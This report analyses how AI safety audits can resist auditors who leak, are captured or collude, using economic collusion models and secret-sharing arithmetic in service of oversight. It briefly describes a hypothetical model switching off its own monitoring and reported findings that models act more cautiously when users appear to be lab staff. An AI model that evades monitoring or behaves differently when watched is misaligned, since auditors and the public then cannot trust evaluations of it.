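# Designing AI audits that withstand a leaking, captured or colluding auditor

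## What an AI audit is and how the auditor can fail

An AI audit is an examination, by outsiders, of what an AI company claims about the safety and security of its models. Labs, the companies that train the most capable models, may claim that a model gives no real help to someone building a weapon, that its filters withstand attempts to bypass them, or that thieves cannot reach the files it runs from. Few readers can test these claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding form of audit, in which third parties use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a lab's claims and evaluate its systems and conduct against relevant standards. Verifying means establishing whether a particular statement is true, such as a lab's figure for the computing power used in a training run. Evaluating means measuring something, such as how well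 a model writes working attack code.

Some of the most important details about an AI system, like the weak points of a safeguard, would help attackers if published, and others are trade secrets. An auditor therefore examines them on the public's behalf and reports a conclusion. The public then has to trust the auditor's word instead of the lab's.

### The parties

Four parties take part in an AI audit. The lab builds the model, keeps it on computers it controls and decides when to release it. Today the lab usually also picks its auditor and negotiates the terms in private, and it sometimes pays for the audit. An auditor is any outside party that checks a lab's claims for the benefit of others. It can be a research organisation such as METR or Apollo Research, a commercial testing firm, or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. The regulator sets standards, may license auditors,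 and may receive a full report when everyone else gets a summary. The public, which includes users, investors, insurers and bystanders, carries much of the risk and sees only what the lab and the auditor publish.

The term "audit" covers several different jobs. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the labs' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists three: confirming the lab's tests by rerunning or reviewing them, testing the same claims by other methods, and lending expertise that the lab lacks. Lending expertise is closer to contract work than to checking. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, distinguishes producing facts from weighing evidence, and doubts that one organisation should do both. A security tester who tries to break into a lab's network produces a fact, while a reviewer who judges whether the argument in the lab's risk report holds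 up is weighing evidence. This distinction also matters when an auditor is unreliable, because a second team can repeat a break-in attempt more easily than it can repeat a judgement.

### What auditors check

An audit can cover the model's behaviour (what it can do and what it tends to do unprompted), the safeguards around it (filters, monitors, trained refusals), the lab's security against thieves and saboteurs, and its internal practice (who decides on a release and whether staff follow the written policy). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine all of these for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms from ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

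They also insist on auditing the company and not only its best-known product. A narrower audit can be accurate and still mislead its readers. A lab runs many versions of its models at once, and an auditor who clears the public one may miss an internal version with wider permissions. Somebody may add a tool or loosen a filter after the audit ends, so that the report no longer matches the system in use. The public interface may also be well guarded while the storage behind it is not.

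### What auditors may see

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any input. Access to a model ranges from typing questions to handling the weights directly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and treats information about the model separately. The table adds what a leak at each level of access could expose.

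| Access | What the auditor can do | What it adds | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send queries and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with filters switched off | Finds dangerous abilities and ways past the safeguards | Working bypass methods; use of a version that refuses nothing |
| Grey-box | See some internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Steadier measurements from fewer samples | Design details, such as the model's size |
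| White-box | See all internals and retrain the model | Closest estimate of worst-case ability | Potentially the weights themselves |
| Records and staff | Read training records, incident reports and decision logs; interview employees | Shows where practice departs from policy | Trade secrets; the layout of the lab's defences |

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, where the auditor misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Filters on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits can leave too few results for a firm conclusion. Time also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

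Testing only from outside can also miss changes in a model's behavior that depend on who the user appears to be. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes work that the non-profit lab Transluce published in August 2026. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only the user identity shown to the model. When users were presented as AI lab employees, answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor who reads only the transcripts is less likely to notice the shift.

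An auditor cannot learn much from documents alone either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily". Staff can explain which documents matter, but auditors also make friends with them.

### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

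While a model runs only on the lab's computers, the lab can cut off a user, watch for abuse or shut the service down. It can't do any of this to a stolen copy of the weights running on someone else's machines. Brundage and colleagues point out that whoever holds stolen weights can also run them without the lab's filters and monitors, which stay on its servers. Refusals that the lab trained into the model are copied with the weights, but further training can remove them. Releasing a replacement model leaves the stolen copy as capable as before, so the loss shrinks only as newer models make those capabilities common.

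Every auditor with deep access adds another way for that file, or secrets nearly as harmful, to leak. Charnock and colleagues' examples of such secrets include methods for defeating safeguards, knowledge of where the classifiers fail, and know-how that an evaluator unintentionally carries from one lab to the next. They consider leaks of proprietary information unlikely and think labs can contain the risk with temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and interfaces that let an auditor study a model's internals without holding the weights. Their view is reasonable, but it relies on practice in other industries, where a stolen document seldom does anything by itself. In any case, the access an auditor needs for an informative audit also increases the harm a leak could do.

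### Leak, capture and collusion

Take an invented lab, Alder, and an invented auditor, Birch.

A leak happens when secrets or dangerous capabilities escape through the auditor, whether by theft, carelessness or intent. For example, a Birch engineer might copy test logs to a personal laptop to finish a chart at home. If someone steals the laptop, they also get a prompt in the logs that defeats Alder's filter on biological weapons, even though Birch's report on Alder may be entirely accurate.

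Capture happens when the auditor or the regulator comes to serve the lab's interests, and it doesn't require a deal between them. Birch's team has worked at Alder's offices for two years, Alder supplies most of Birch's income, and two former colleagues now work for Alder. When a test gives a borderline result, the team discusses it with Alder's engineers, whom they like and respect, and settles on the milder reading. Nobody asked them to do this, and they would defend the verdict sincerely.

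Collusion is an agreement, open or tacit, to hide or soften a finding in return for a benefit. For example, Birch discovers that Alder's model switched off its own monitoring in one run out of fifty. An Alder manager mentions that next year's contract will go to a "constructive" partner, and Birch leaves the result out of its report. The contract is a side payment, which is anything of value that a lab can give an auditor for silence, such as fees, jobs or future access.

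Collusion differs from capture in that a colluding auditor knows what it is hiding. Either party to the collusion can expose the other, so a large enough reward for confessing may break the deal. A captured auditor has nothing to confess because its judgement was biased before there was any finding to suppress. The more promising remedies for capture are replacing the people who do the audit or changing what they depend on.

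The distinction is less clear in real cases. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor whose fee does not depend on the result may still suspect that future work or access does. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations, vulnerable to direct financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. This exposure varies. Buck, replying to a reader, writes that Redwood Research could survive losing its official dealings with the labs.

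Audits can also fail because the auditor is incompetent or because the lab deceives an honest auditor, and these failures need different remedies. An incompetent auditor makes mistakes, which need not favour the lab. Birch, for example, might ask clumsy questions and miss an ability that a better team would have found. Skill, time and a second look help with that. A lab might deceive an auditor by handing over a tamer version of the model than the one it sells, or by concealing a training run. The defence against this is evidence that the lab cannot easily fake. Brundage and colleagues expect audits lasting weeks or months to catch mistakes far more often than deliberate deception. They assume that at least one auditor is honest and competent even in the multiyear audits they describe, which have full access to the lab's models.

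Outsiders can't easily tell a captured auditor from a bribed, inept or deceived one, because all four can publish the same clean report.

### Where the remedies conflict

The obvious answer to a bribed auditor is to hire several. Suppose that a lab can buy any one auditor's silence with probability *q*, that any auditor leaks with probability *p*, and that these events are independent. With *n* auditors, each holding the full secret and each free to publish alone, the chances are

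$$P(\text{all silent}) = q^n, \qquad P(\text{at least one leak}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Suppose each auditor independently has a 20% chance of staying silent (*q*) and a 2% chance of leaking (*p*), figures chosen only for illustration. With three auditors, the chance that all stay silent falls to 0.8%, but the chance that at least one leaks rises to about 6%. With five, the chances are 0.03% and nearly 10%. If a leak means stolen weights, the fourth and fifth auditors may do more harm than good.

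The benefit of adding auditors depends heavily on the assumptions. If the lab decides which reports come out, extra auditors add leaks and almost no candour. The auditors' independence is also doubtful when the same few labs fund them all, because one influence can then compromise several of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for several organisations at each lab and for evaluators to state publicly where they disagree, which at least makes a lone dissenter visible.

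An auditor with many clients depends less on any one lab for its income, but its staff also take what they learn at one lab into rival labs.

Long tenure also makes auditors more knowledgeable but can make them less independent. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to stay for years at the higher levels of assurance, because a newcomer does not know where a lab keeps its awkward records. Over those years, Chiodo notes, the auditor also gets a badge, a desk, Friday drinks and colleagues one would rather not criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating auditors would limit these friendships but lose the skill they had built up. Waiting periods between working for a lab and auditing it are hard to impose because there are too few eligible people, since many of the experts have worked for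 a lab or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues suggest using recent lab employees for narrow technical tasks but not as lead auditors.

Confidentiality protects model weights and the auditor's own tests, which lose their value once a lab can train on them. It also makes a lenient verdict harder to detect. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an accusation, for reports whose conclusions depend on facts they leave out. If a report says "Based on private facts, things look ok", the reader cannot tell whether that is a careful summary or a favour to the lab. Redaction rules only partly solve this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the company could remove security-sensitive or proprietary material from auditors' reports but could not cut a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Somebody still has to decide whether a given paragraph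 is sensitive or merely unfavourable, and Edwards expects that decision to be political and commercial.

### Practice in late 2026

AI auditing in December 2026 is mostly voluntary and is changing quickly. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users and that their assessments were one-off snapshots. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends that labs host embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a lab with employee-like access. OpenAI named its first four such partners on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but judged that it fell short of the employee-level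 access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Many of the researchers in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also judged that it fell short. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies have since agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* covers the first steps in US state law. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

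### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence on how auditors fail comes from outside AI. Economic models can be used to calculate when a bribe is worth taking and how large a reward for honesty must be to outweigh it, given assumptions about what each side knows and wants. Cryptographic theorems offer firmer guarantees, such as that no group smaller than a chosen size can reconstruct a secret, but only against the attacks the theorem covers. Field experiments can isolate the effect of changing who picks and pays an auditor, though in industries very different from software. Engineering trials test whether an auditor can examine a model that stays hidden from them, how large the model can be, and how much the examination costs. Accounting scandals show how capture and collusion develop inside real firms over years, and nuclear inspectors have long experience of checking objects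 whose design they must not learn. The most direct evidence comes from AI evaluators' own incidents, contracts and career moves, but that record is short and contains only the failures that somebody noticed. Laws and draft laws show how far governments are willing to divide the auditor's job among several parties.

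## Economic models of collusion and capture

Economists treat the corruptible inspector as a problem of contract design, asking how much an inspector must earn from honest reporting before a bribe stops working. Jean Tirole set out the standard model in 1986. In it, an agent does some work and knows something about itself that others don't, but that a supervisor can find out. A principal wants this information, can't get it alone, and sets how the other two are paid. In an AI audit, the lab is the agent and the auditor is the supervisor. The principal is whoever relies on the report and can reward or punish the auditor for it, such as a regulator or an insurer.

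### When honesty pays

With Alder as the lab and Birch as the auditor, the model runs in five steps.

1. The principal fixes what Alder and Birch will receive, depending on what Birch reports.
2. Alder learns whether its model has a serious flaw. Birch investigates and either obtains proof of the flaw or finds nothing, and Alder knows which.
3. Alder and Birch may strike a private bargain, with a side payment in return for a particular report.
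4. Birch reports. It can hide proof that it has, but it can't forge proof that it lacks.
5. The principal pays according to the report, and Alder makes the side payment.

The only lie open to Birch is to say that it found nothing, and Alder will buy that lie only when there is proof to hide. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, worked out the price for a regulated monopoly. A firm with low costs can pose as a firm with high costs and pocket the difference. An agency with proof of the low costs can end this by telling Congress, so the firm's stake in silence is the profit it would lose. To keep the agency honest, Congress needs

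$$(1+\lambda)(s_1-s_0)\ \ge\ \Phi,$$

where *s*₁ is the agency's pay when it reports the proof, *s*₀ its pay when it reports nothing, and Φ the firm's stake. The firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar. Some of the value disappears because a bribe carries a risk of prosecution, because favours such as lavish dinners are worth less to an official than the money they cost, and because some officials dislike betraying the public. With *r* for the auditor's gain from reporting, *S* for the lab's stake and η = 1/(1 + λ) for the efficiency of side payments, the condition becomes

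$$r \ \ge\ \eta S.$$

To prevent collusion, the auditor's gain from reporting a problem must be at least what the lab would lose from the report, multiplied by the fraction of a side payment's value that reaches the auditor.

A principal who foresees a bribe can offer the auditor the same amount to report honestly, and under the model's assumptions this is never worse for the principal than tolerating bribery. In the model's solution, therefore, nobody pays a bribe. The threat of collusion still does harm through the rewards and restrictions needed to prevent it, which is why Laffont and Tirole call actual collusion the "tip of the iceberg". The absence of known bribes among AI auditors is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

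Voluntary AI audits also lack the principal on whom all this depends. An auditor that reports a harsh finding risks losing future work, so *r* is probably below zero, in which case the condition fails even if the lab offers nothing.

### The price of silence

Suppose a damaging finding would cost Alder $500 million in delayed sales, and an auditor receives only 20% of the value of any side payment (λ = 4). Alder would spend at most $500 million to keep the auditor silent, so the auditor would receive at most $100 million. A lone auditor would therefore need to gain $100 million from reporting to refuse the deal. That is an unrealistic sum for a small research organisation, although the principal would owe it only when there was proof to report.

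Using several auditors reduces the reward needed to keep each one honest. If each of *n* auditors holds the proof, can publish it alone and would earn *r* by doing so, Alder has to pay all of them to stay silent, which it can't afford once *nr* exceeds η*S*. The sums below assume a reward of $30 million per auditor.

| Auditors | What they must receive in total | What that costs Alder | Worth it to save $500m? |
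|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30m | $150m | Yes |
| 3 | $90m | $450m | Yes |
| 4 | $120m | $600m | No |
| 5 | $150m | $750m | No |

The figures are invented, and a common-cause failure among the auditors would undo the conclusion.

A heavier penalty for failing an audit gives the lab more reason to bribe the auditor. If a legislature adds a $300 million fine for failing, Alder's stake rises to $800 million and the benefits it can afford to deliver rise to $160 million, which puts five auditors within its means. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) derived this effect for company managers: a heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager may offer, and with it the cost of preventing collusion. But the paper also found auditors useful only when the manager's liability is high, since a report that triggers no consequences has little value. A fine for bribery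 itself, by contrast, makes side payments less efficient without changing the lab's stake.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress lowers the stake by offering the monopoly a contract closer to reimbursing its costs, which leaves less profit to protect. The firm then has less reason to become efficient, and prices rise. An AI regulator might lower the stake by ordering a specific repair and a two-month delay instead of choosing between a ban and approval. If that cuts Alder's stake to $50 million, a reward of $10 million is enough. But a lab that fears the audit less likewise has less reason to fix its model beforehand.

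They also consider the harsher option of letting only the efficient firm operate. A low-cost firm then gains nothing by posing as a high-cost one, so there is no profit for the agency to help it hide. A rule that no model may be released without proof of safety would have a similar appeal, because hiding bad evidence would no longer be enough to get a release. But it would also block safe models whose makers couldn't prove they were safe, and it would replace the temptation to hide evidence with a temptation to fabricate it.

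### Back-checks, and who carries them out

A penalty can replace some or all of the reward. If a back-check takes place with probability *c* and always exposes a false clean report, and the auditor then loses *F*, honesty pays when

$$r + cF\ \ge\ \eta S.$$

With no reward and a 10% back-check rate, deterring a $100 million bribe requires a $1 billion fine. Few auditors could pay that much, and one with only $20 million in assets has an expected loss of $2 million even if the legal fine is far higher. A $30 million reward lowers the necessary fine to $700 million, and also raising the back-check rate to 50% lowers it to $140 million. Prison or the loss of a licence may deter people who can't pay.

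This arithmetic assumes that the back-checker is honest. Kofman and Lawarrée make that assumption explicitly in their 1993 model. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors are honest but expensive, so the shareholders save money by sending the external ones at random. Like their internal auditor, an embedded evaluator is well informed, always present and exposed to temptation. The external auditor would be an inspector who never works for labs and arrives unannounced.

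Random visits deter only if the auditor believes they will happen. If the threat of visits keeps reports honest, each visit seems like a waste of money, and the principal is tempted to cancel it. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) find that, without a binding commitment to audit, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be totally useless, even with very stiff sanctions on fraud. A legally required and funded back-check rate is therefore worth more than a regulator's stated intention to re-check from time to time.

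The back-checker may take bribes too. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) starts with two corruptible auditors who examine the same firm at the same time. If their reports disagree, the one with proof earns a reward and the liar pays a penalty. If they agree, there is no reward or penalty. Suppose Alder splits its $100 million bribe evenly between Birch and a second auditor, Cedar, while the reward is $60 million and the penalty $55 million. If Cedar stays silent, Birch gets $60 million for reporting and $50 million for silence. If Cedar reports, Birch gets nothing extra for reporting and loses $5 million by staying silent. Birch does better by reporting in both cases, and so does Cedar. When both are honest, their reports agree, so the principal pays no reward.

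Two full audits cost twice as much, so Kofman and Lawarrée next send the second auditor only some of the time, after a clean report, without telling either auditor whether it is first or second. The $1 billion fine then no longer reliably prevents bribery. An honest outcome is still possible, because an auditor who expects the other to report will fear the penalty. But if each expects the other to take the bribe, nobody expects to be caught, and the size of the penalty makes no difference. With a 10% chance of a second visit and a reward of $100 million, an auditor in this corrupt outcome will accept anything above about $9 million, and Alder can offer each of them up to $91 million. Alder and both auditors prefer this outcome to the honest one, so it is the more likely result.

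Their solution is to tell the second auditor its position only some of the time. An auditor who knows it is second also knows that the first one lied, so it can collect the full reward and won't accept less. Alder can't tell which auditors are informed and can't afford to pay every second auditor that much, so the first auditor faces a real risk of exposure. If the principal sends a second auditor half the time and informs it half of those times, their formulas require, for example, a reward of $85 million and a penalty slightly above $215 million.

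Kofman and Lawarrée describe the failure of penalties as a "knife-edge result" and don't claim that it is general. Their remedy also requires that the auditors never talk to each other, which they think reasonable where the principal can draw on a very large pool of auditors. AI has no such pool, and OpenAI's embedded programme alone puts four of the field's evaluators in one lab. The use they propose, in the US tax service, is closer to the AI case in one respect, because the law forbids showing tax returns to outsiders, so the checkers must come from the same closed group as the people they check.

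Paying auditors enough to deter collusion may also cost more than it is worth. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, suppose that some auditors are honest by nature and that the principal can't tell which. Rewards large enough to stop the dishonest ones from taking bribes also go to the honest ones, who would have refused anyway. If nine auditors in ten are honest, most of the money changes no one's behaviour, and the principal might prefer to tolerate collusion by the tenth. That could make sense for audits of expense accounts, but it is harder to accept for AI audits, where a single suppressed finding might concern a model's help with a biological weapon.

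### Splitting what each auditor knows

Auditors who duplicate each other's work all hold the same secret. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) examine dividing the task instead, so that each regulator sees only part of the firm's private information. They conclude that this reduces each regulator's discretion and makes collusion easier to prevent, even when none of the regulators is public-spirited.

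For example, Birch has proof that Alder's safeguards fail, and Cedar, working separately, may have proof that Alder guards its weights badly. Hiding Birch's finding saves Alder $500 million if nothing else comes out, but only $200 million if Cedar's finding will delay the release anyway. An auditor who knew whether Cedar had proof could price its silence exactly. Birch doesn't know, so if it wants to propose a deal that Alder will accept in either case, it can ask for no more than $40 million, which is the $200 million saving at 20% efficiency. A reward of $40 million is then enough to keep Birch honest, while a fully informed auditor would need up to $100 million.

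The saving depends on Birch's caution. Laffont and Martimort find the result robust as long as side contracts are limited to "safe side-contracting offers", meaning offers that the firm accepts whatever its hidden characteristics. The saving may not hold if Birch instead demands the full $100 million and accepts an occasional refusal. Splitting the audit also lowers its quality, because a weak safeguard and badly guarded weights may each look tolerable to a specialist who never sees the other. Somebody has to consider the two together, and that person regains much of the knowledge that the split was supposed to disperse.

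### A public-interest group at the table

Contracts and penalties treat the auditor as an opponent, but much inspection depends on cooperation. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) argues that the conditions that produce cooperation between regulator and firm also produce capture and corruption. People who meet repeatedly and have room for judgement learn to trust each other, which can help them solve a safety problem or hide it. The usual remedies are to rotate staff, limit discretion and have each agency oversee several industries, but all three also make cooperation harder.

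Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the relationship between regulator and firm but include a public-interest group. Under this arrangement, called tripartism, the group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations with the firm, and the same standing as the regulator to bring a case. The firm and the regulator can still reach a flexible settlement, but they can't hide it from the group, which can enforce the rules if the regulator won't. In an AI audit, a consumer or civil-liberties organisation might read Birch's full report, attend the meeting where Alder and Birch discuss a borderline result, and go to court if the regulator ignored the result.

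A public hearing is a weaker version, in which advocacy groups can challenge a proposed rule but don't sit in on the bargaining. Laffont and Tirole's companion paper on regulatory institutions (1988) covers the case of a regulator who identifies with the industry. In that case, how much a hearing helps depends on how effective those groups are, and a group that sees only a redacted report won't be very effective.

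The lab can also influence the group. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite's proposals, finds that they underrate the "subtle and multifarious influences of interest groups" and doubts that giving regulatory powers to such groups would serve the general welfare. Laffont and Tirole's 1988 model points to a related difficulty. It includes local residents harmed by a factory's pollution. When Congress is uninformed, it orders less production, which benefits the residents, and leaves the firm more profit. The residents and the firm oppose each other in public, but both gain from the agency's silence, so their pressures add up instead of cancelling. Ordinary customers in the same model benefit from disclosure and so have no reason to bribe anyone. A watchdog for AI audits should therefore be a body that gains from disclosure, and a group that is hostile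 to the labs does not necessarily do so.

Giving an untested group full information is also much riskier in AI than in factory inspection, because the group would learn working ways around a lab's safeguards. The proposal would probably have to exclude weights and bypass methods, and the group would again have to trust the auditor on those subjects.

### Theories of capture

The theory of capture predates these models and began with whole industries. Stigler (1971) described a market in which industries demand regulation and the political process supplies it, so that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and run "primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now identify it with the idea. Stigler borrowed the mechanism from Mancur Olson's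 work on collective action. If a lax rule is worth $1 billion in total to five labs and costs 250 million people the same amount, each lab has $200 million at stake and each person has $4, so only the labs will hire lobbyists.

The theory soon had to be widened, because organised consumers won some large fights in the 1970s. Sam Peltzman recast the regulator as someone who balances competing groups and doesn't always favour business. Richard Epstein, in the title of his contribution to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), accepts that regulation is political but says that industry "often comes second".

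Laffont and Tirole argue that information is what an agency has to sell, because Congress lacks the time and expertise to check what the agency leaves out. In their account, cash bribes are rare, and the prospect of a job with the regulated firm is a much more common inducement. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former US assistant secretary of defense, on the "subtle, but debilitating effect" that such jobs have on officers who oversee contractors. They also list friendships, a firm's willingness to refrain from criticising the agency in public, and pressure through elected politicians. They note that banning officials from taking such jobs is costly when few people have the expertise. Their model treats all these channels as payments, so much of what they call capture is tacit collusion in this report's terms.

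Capture is also easy to allege. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the economic historian David Moss want the accuser to state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could contradict, and then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's wishes and that the industry deliberately brought this about. Reiss (2012) similarly argues that whether a close relationship between regulators and industry serves or undermines the public is an empirical question, since industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects.

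For Birch, the proof might start with the logs of its borderline tests. Teams with no ties to Alder would grade them blind, and a consistent gap between their verdicts and Birch's would be evidence of leniency. Showing that Alder intended it would be much harder. In the earlier example of capture, nobody at Alder asked for anything, so Birch would be cleared under this standard. The standard is good for accusing a named organisation but too strict for choosing precautions, since a regulator can rotate Birch's staff without first proving wrongdoing.

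### Repeated dealings

Tirole's model has a single audit and assumes that the colluding parties keep their private bargain, although no court would enforce it. Repeated dealings give them a reason to keep it. Alder can pay Birch in instalments, with one contract this year and another next year, and stop if Birch talks. Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge that collusion becomes more likely when their two-auditor game is repeated.

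Repetition also makes side payments more efficient, perhaps far above the 20% in the example. A cash bribe loses most of its value to risk, but a job that Alder had to fill anyway costs Alder almost nothing extra and is worth a great deal to the person who gets it. If side payments kept their full value, Alder could deliver benefits of $500 million, and it would take seventeen auditors with $30 million rewards to make their silence too expensive to buy. The number of auditors needed therefore depends on how efficient side payments are, which nobody has measured for AI labs. Banning jobs, shares and follow-on contracts for a period after an audit may do more to prevent collusion than adding a fifth or sixth auditor.

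### Extortion and false accusation

Paying auditors for bad news gives them a reason to fabricate it. Kofman and Lawarrée describe framing and blackmail as a separate problem that economists seemed not to have studied, and rule it out by assuming that the auditor needs verifiable evidence and can't falsify it without the firm's help. Laffont and Tirole also work mostly with verifiable evidence. They consider an agency that extorts money from consumers by threatening to hide a finding that would help them, but dismiss the threat because the agency would earn more by reporting the finding when it had to choose. An agency that deals with many parties might still build a reputation for carrying out such threats.

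Much AI evidence is open to interpretation. For example, readers can disagree about whether a model "schemed" in a transcript. Suppose Birch, an auditor, stands to earn $100 million for a damaging report and can write a plausible one about a sound model. Alder, the lab, would have to give Birch $100 million in benefits to stop the report, the same amount it would pay if the model were dangerous. An auditor can therefore extort a careful lab as well as collude with a careless one to help it escape punishment. If the lab pays the same amount either way, it loses its financial reason to be careful.

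Rewards suit reproducible findings, such as a prompt that defeats a filter every time, much better than overall judgements about risk. Fixed pay is safer for those judgements, although it does nothing to outbid a bribe. A field trial of environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, combined fixed pay with back-checks of their accuracy.

Kofman and Lawarrée also cap the auditor's reward at what the firm stands to lose from the finding, because above that point the two can profit by staging a discovery. If admitting a minor flaw costs Alder $20 million and the reward for finding one is $30 million, Alder and the auditor can plant the flaw, report it and share the $10 million difference. A single bounty for every finding would therefore be too small for serious flaws and would encourage staged discoveries of minor ones.

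### Shared outlook

All these conditions assume that the auditor knows the truth and decides what to do with it. A captured team like Birch's believes its own report. A $30 million reward for disclosing a danger has little effect on people who don't think they have found one. It might make them search harder, but they would still judge what they found by the same standards.

Penalties lose force for a similar reason. A team that honestly believes its reports underestimates the chance of being contradicted. Back-checks may contradict one in three of Birch's clean reports, but if the team puts the chance at one in a hundred, it treats a $100 million penalty as an expected loss of only $1 million. The team will correct its estimate only after the first contradiction, which is an argument for frequent back-checks with modest penalties over rare ones with ruinous penalties. The choice of back-checker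 also matters. One from the same professional circle, with the same training and the same friends at Alder, may repeat Birch's misjudgement without being paid to, and the agreement between the two reports would then look like confirmation.

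## Mathematical results on splitting secrets and verdicts

Unlike rewards and penalties, which influence what an auditor wants to do, cryptography can limit what it is able to do. If Birch holds only a fragment of Alder's secret, it can't leak the secret alone, even if its staff are careless or bribed. Each such guarantee holds only while the number of misbehaving parties stays below some limit.

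### Sharing a secret

The standard method for splitting a secret comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*, which takes up a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a curve of degree *k* − 1. The owner of a secret number chooses such a curve that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and gives each of *n* parties one other point on the curve, called a share. Any *k* parties can reconstruct the curve and find the secret, but fewer than *k* cannot.

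Suppose Alder locks its incident records with a key and wants any three of five auditors to be able to open them together. The key is the number 6, though a real one would have dozens of digits. Alder draws two random numbers, 4 and 3, and builds a parabola:

$$q(x) = 6 + 4x + 3x^2 \pmod{17}.$$

"Mod 17" means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The auditors receive *q*(1) to *q*(5), which are 13, 9, 11, 2 and 16. When auditors 1, 2 and 3 meet, the algebra for recovering the key reduces to

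$$3q(1) - 3q(2) + q(3) = 39 - 27 + 11 = 23 \equiv 6 \pmod{17}.$$

Auditors 1 and 2 alone can compute only 39 − 27 = 12, so they know that the key is 12 plus the third share. That share could be anything from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different key. Because Alder drew its numbers at random, all seventeen keys remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power will help the pair narrow them down.

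Each share is as long as the secret, so the owner of a large file, such as a set of weights, would encrypt it and split only the key. The scheme also protects a secret only until somebody uses it. Shamir describes a company whose cheque-signing machine accepts cards from any three executives, assembles the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key. Auditors who opened Alder's records this way would have to trust the machine, and afterwards all three would know what the records contain.

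### How often five auditors leak

Suppose that each of five auditors has a 5% chance of leaking whatever it holds, and that their failures are independent. A single auditor with the full secret leaks it 5% of the time. If all five hold full copies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Under 3-of-5 sharing, the secret escapes only if three or more of them leak their shares:

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}(0.05)^j(0.95)^{5-j} \approx 0.12\%.$$

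A higher threshold makes leaks even rarer but the secret easier to lose. In the table, each auditor also has a 5% chance of refusing to cooperate or losing its share.

| Shares needed | Chance that the secret leaks | Chance that nobody can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 (full copies) | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

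Shamir favours the middle row for guarding keys, since it tolerates two lost shares and two stolen ones.

Leaks also add up over time. If the 5% is a yearly risk and nobody replaces the shares, the chance that at least three have leaked after five years is about 8%. Shamir's remedy is to draw a new curve through the same secret and hand out new shares, which can't be combined with the old ones. Replacing the shares every year lowers the five-year risk to about 0.6%, provided the auditors delete the old ones.

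All these figures are for accidental leaks. A deliberate thief would target the three auditors with the weakest security, so the security of the third-weakest auditor matters more than the average.

### When several auditors fail together

If there is also a 1% chance of a common-cause failure that exposes every share at once, such as a flaw in software that all five auditors use, the total risk under 3-of-5 sharing rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared failure, so raising the threshold to 4 or even 5 of 5 still leaves it at about 1%. Once the threshold is reasonable, giving the auditors different software, hosting companies and staff reduces the risk far more than adding a sixth auditor.

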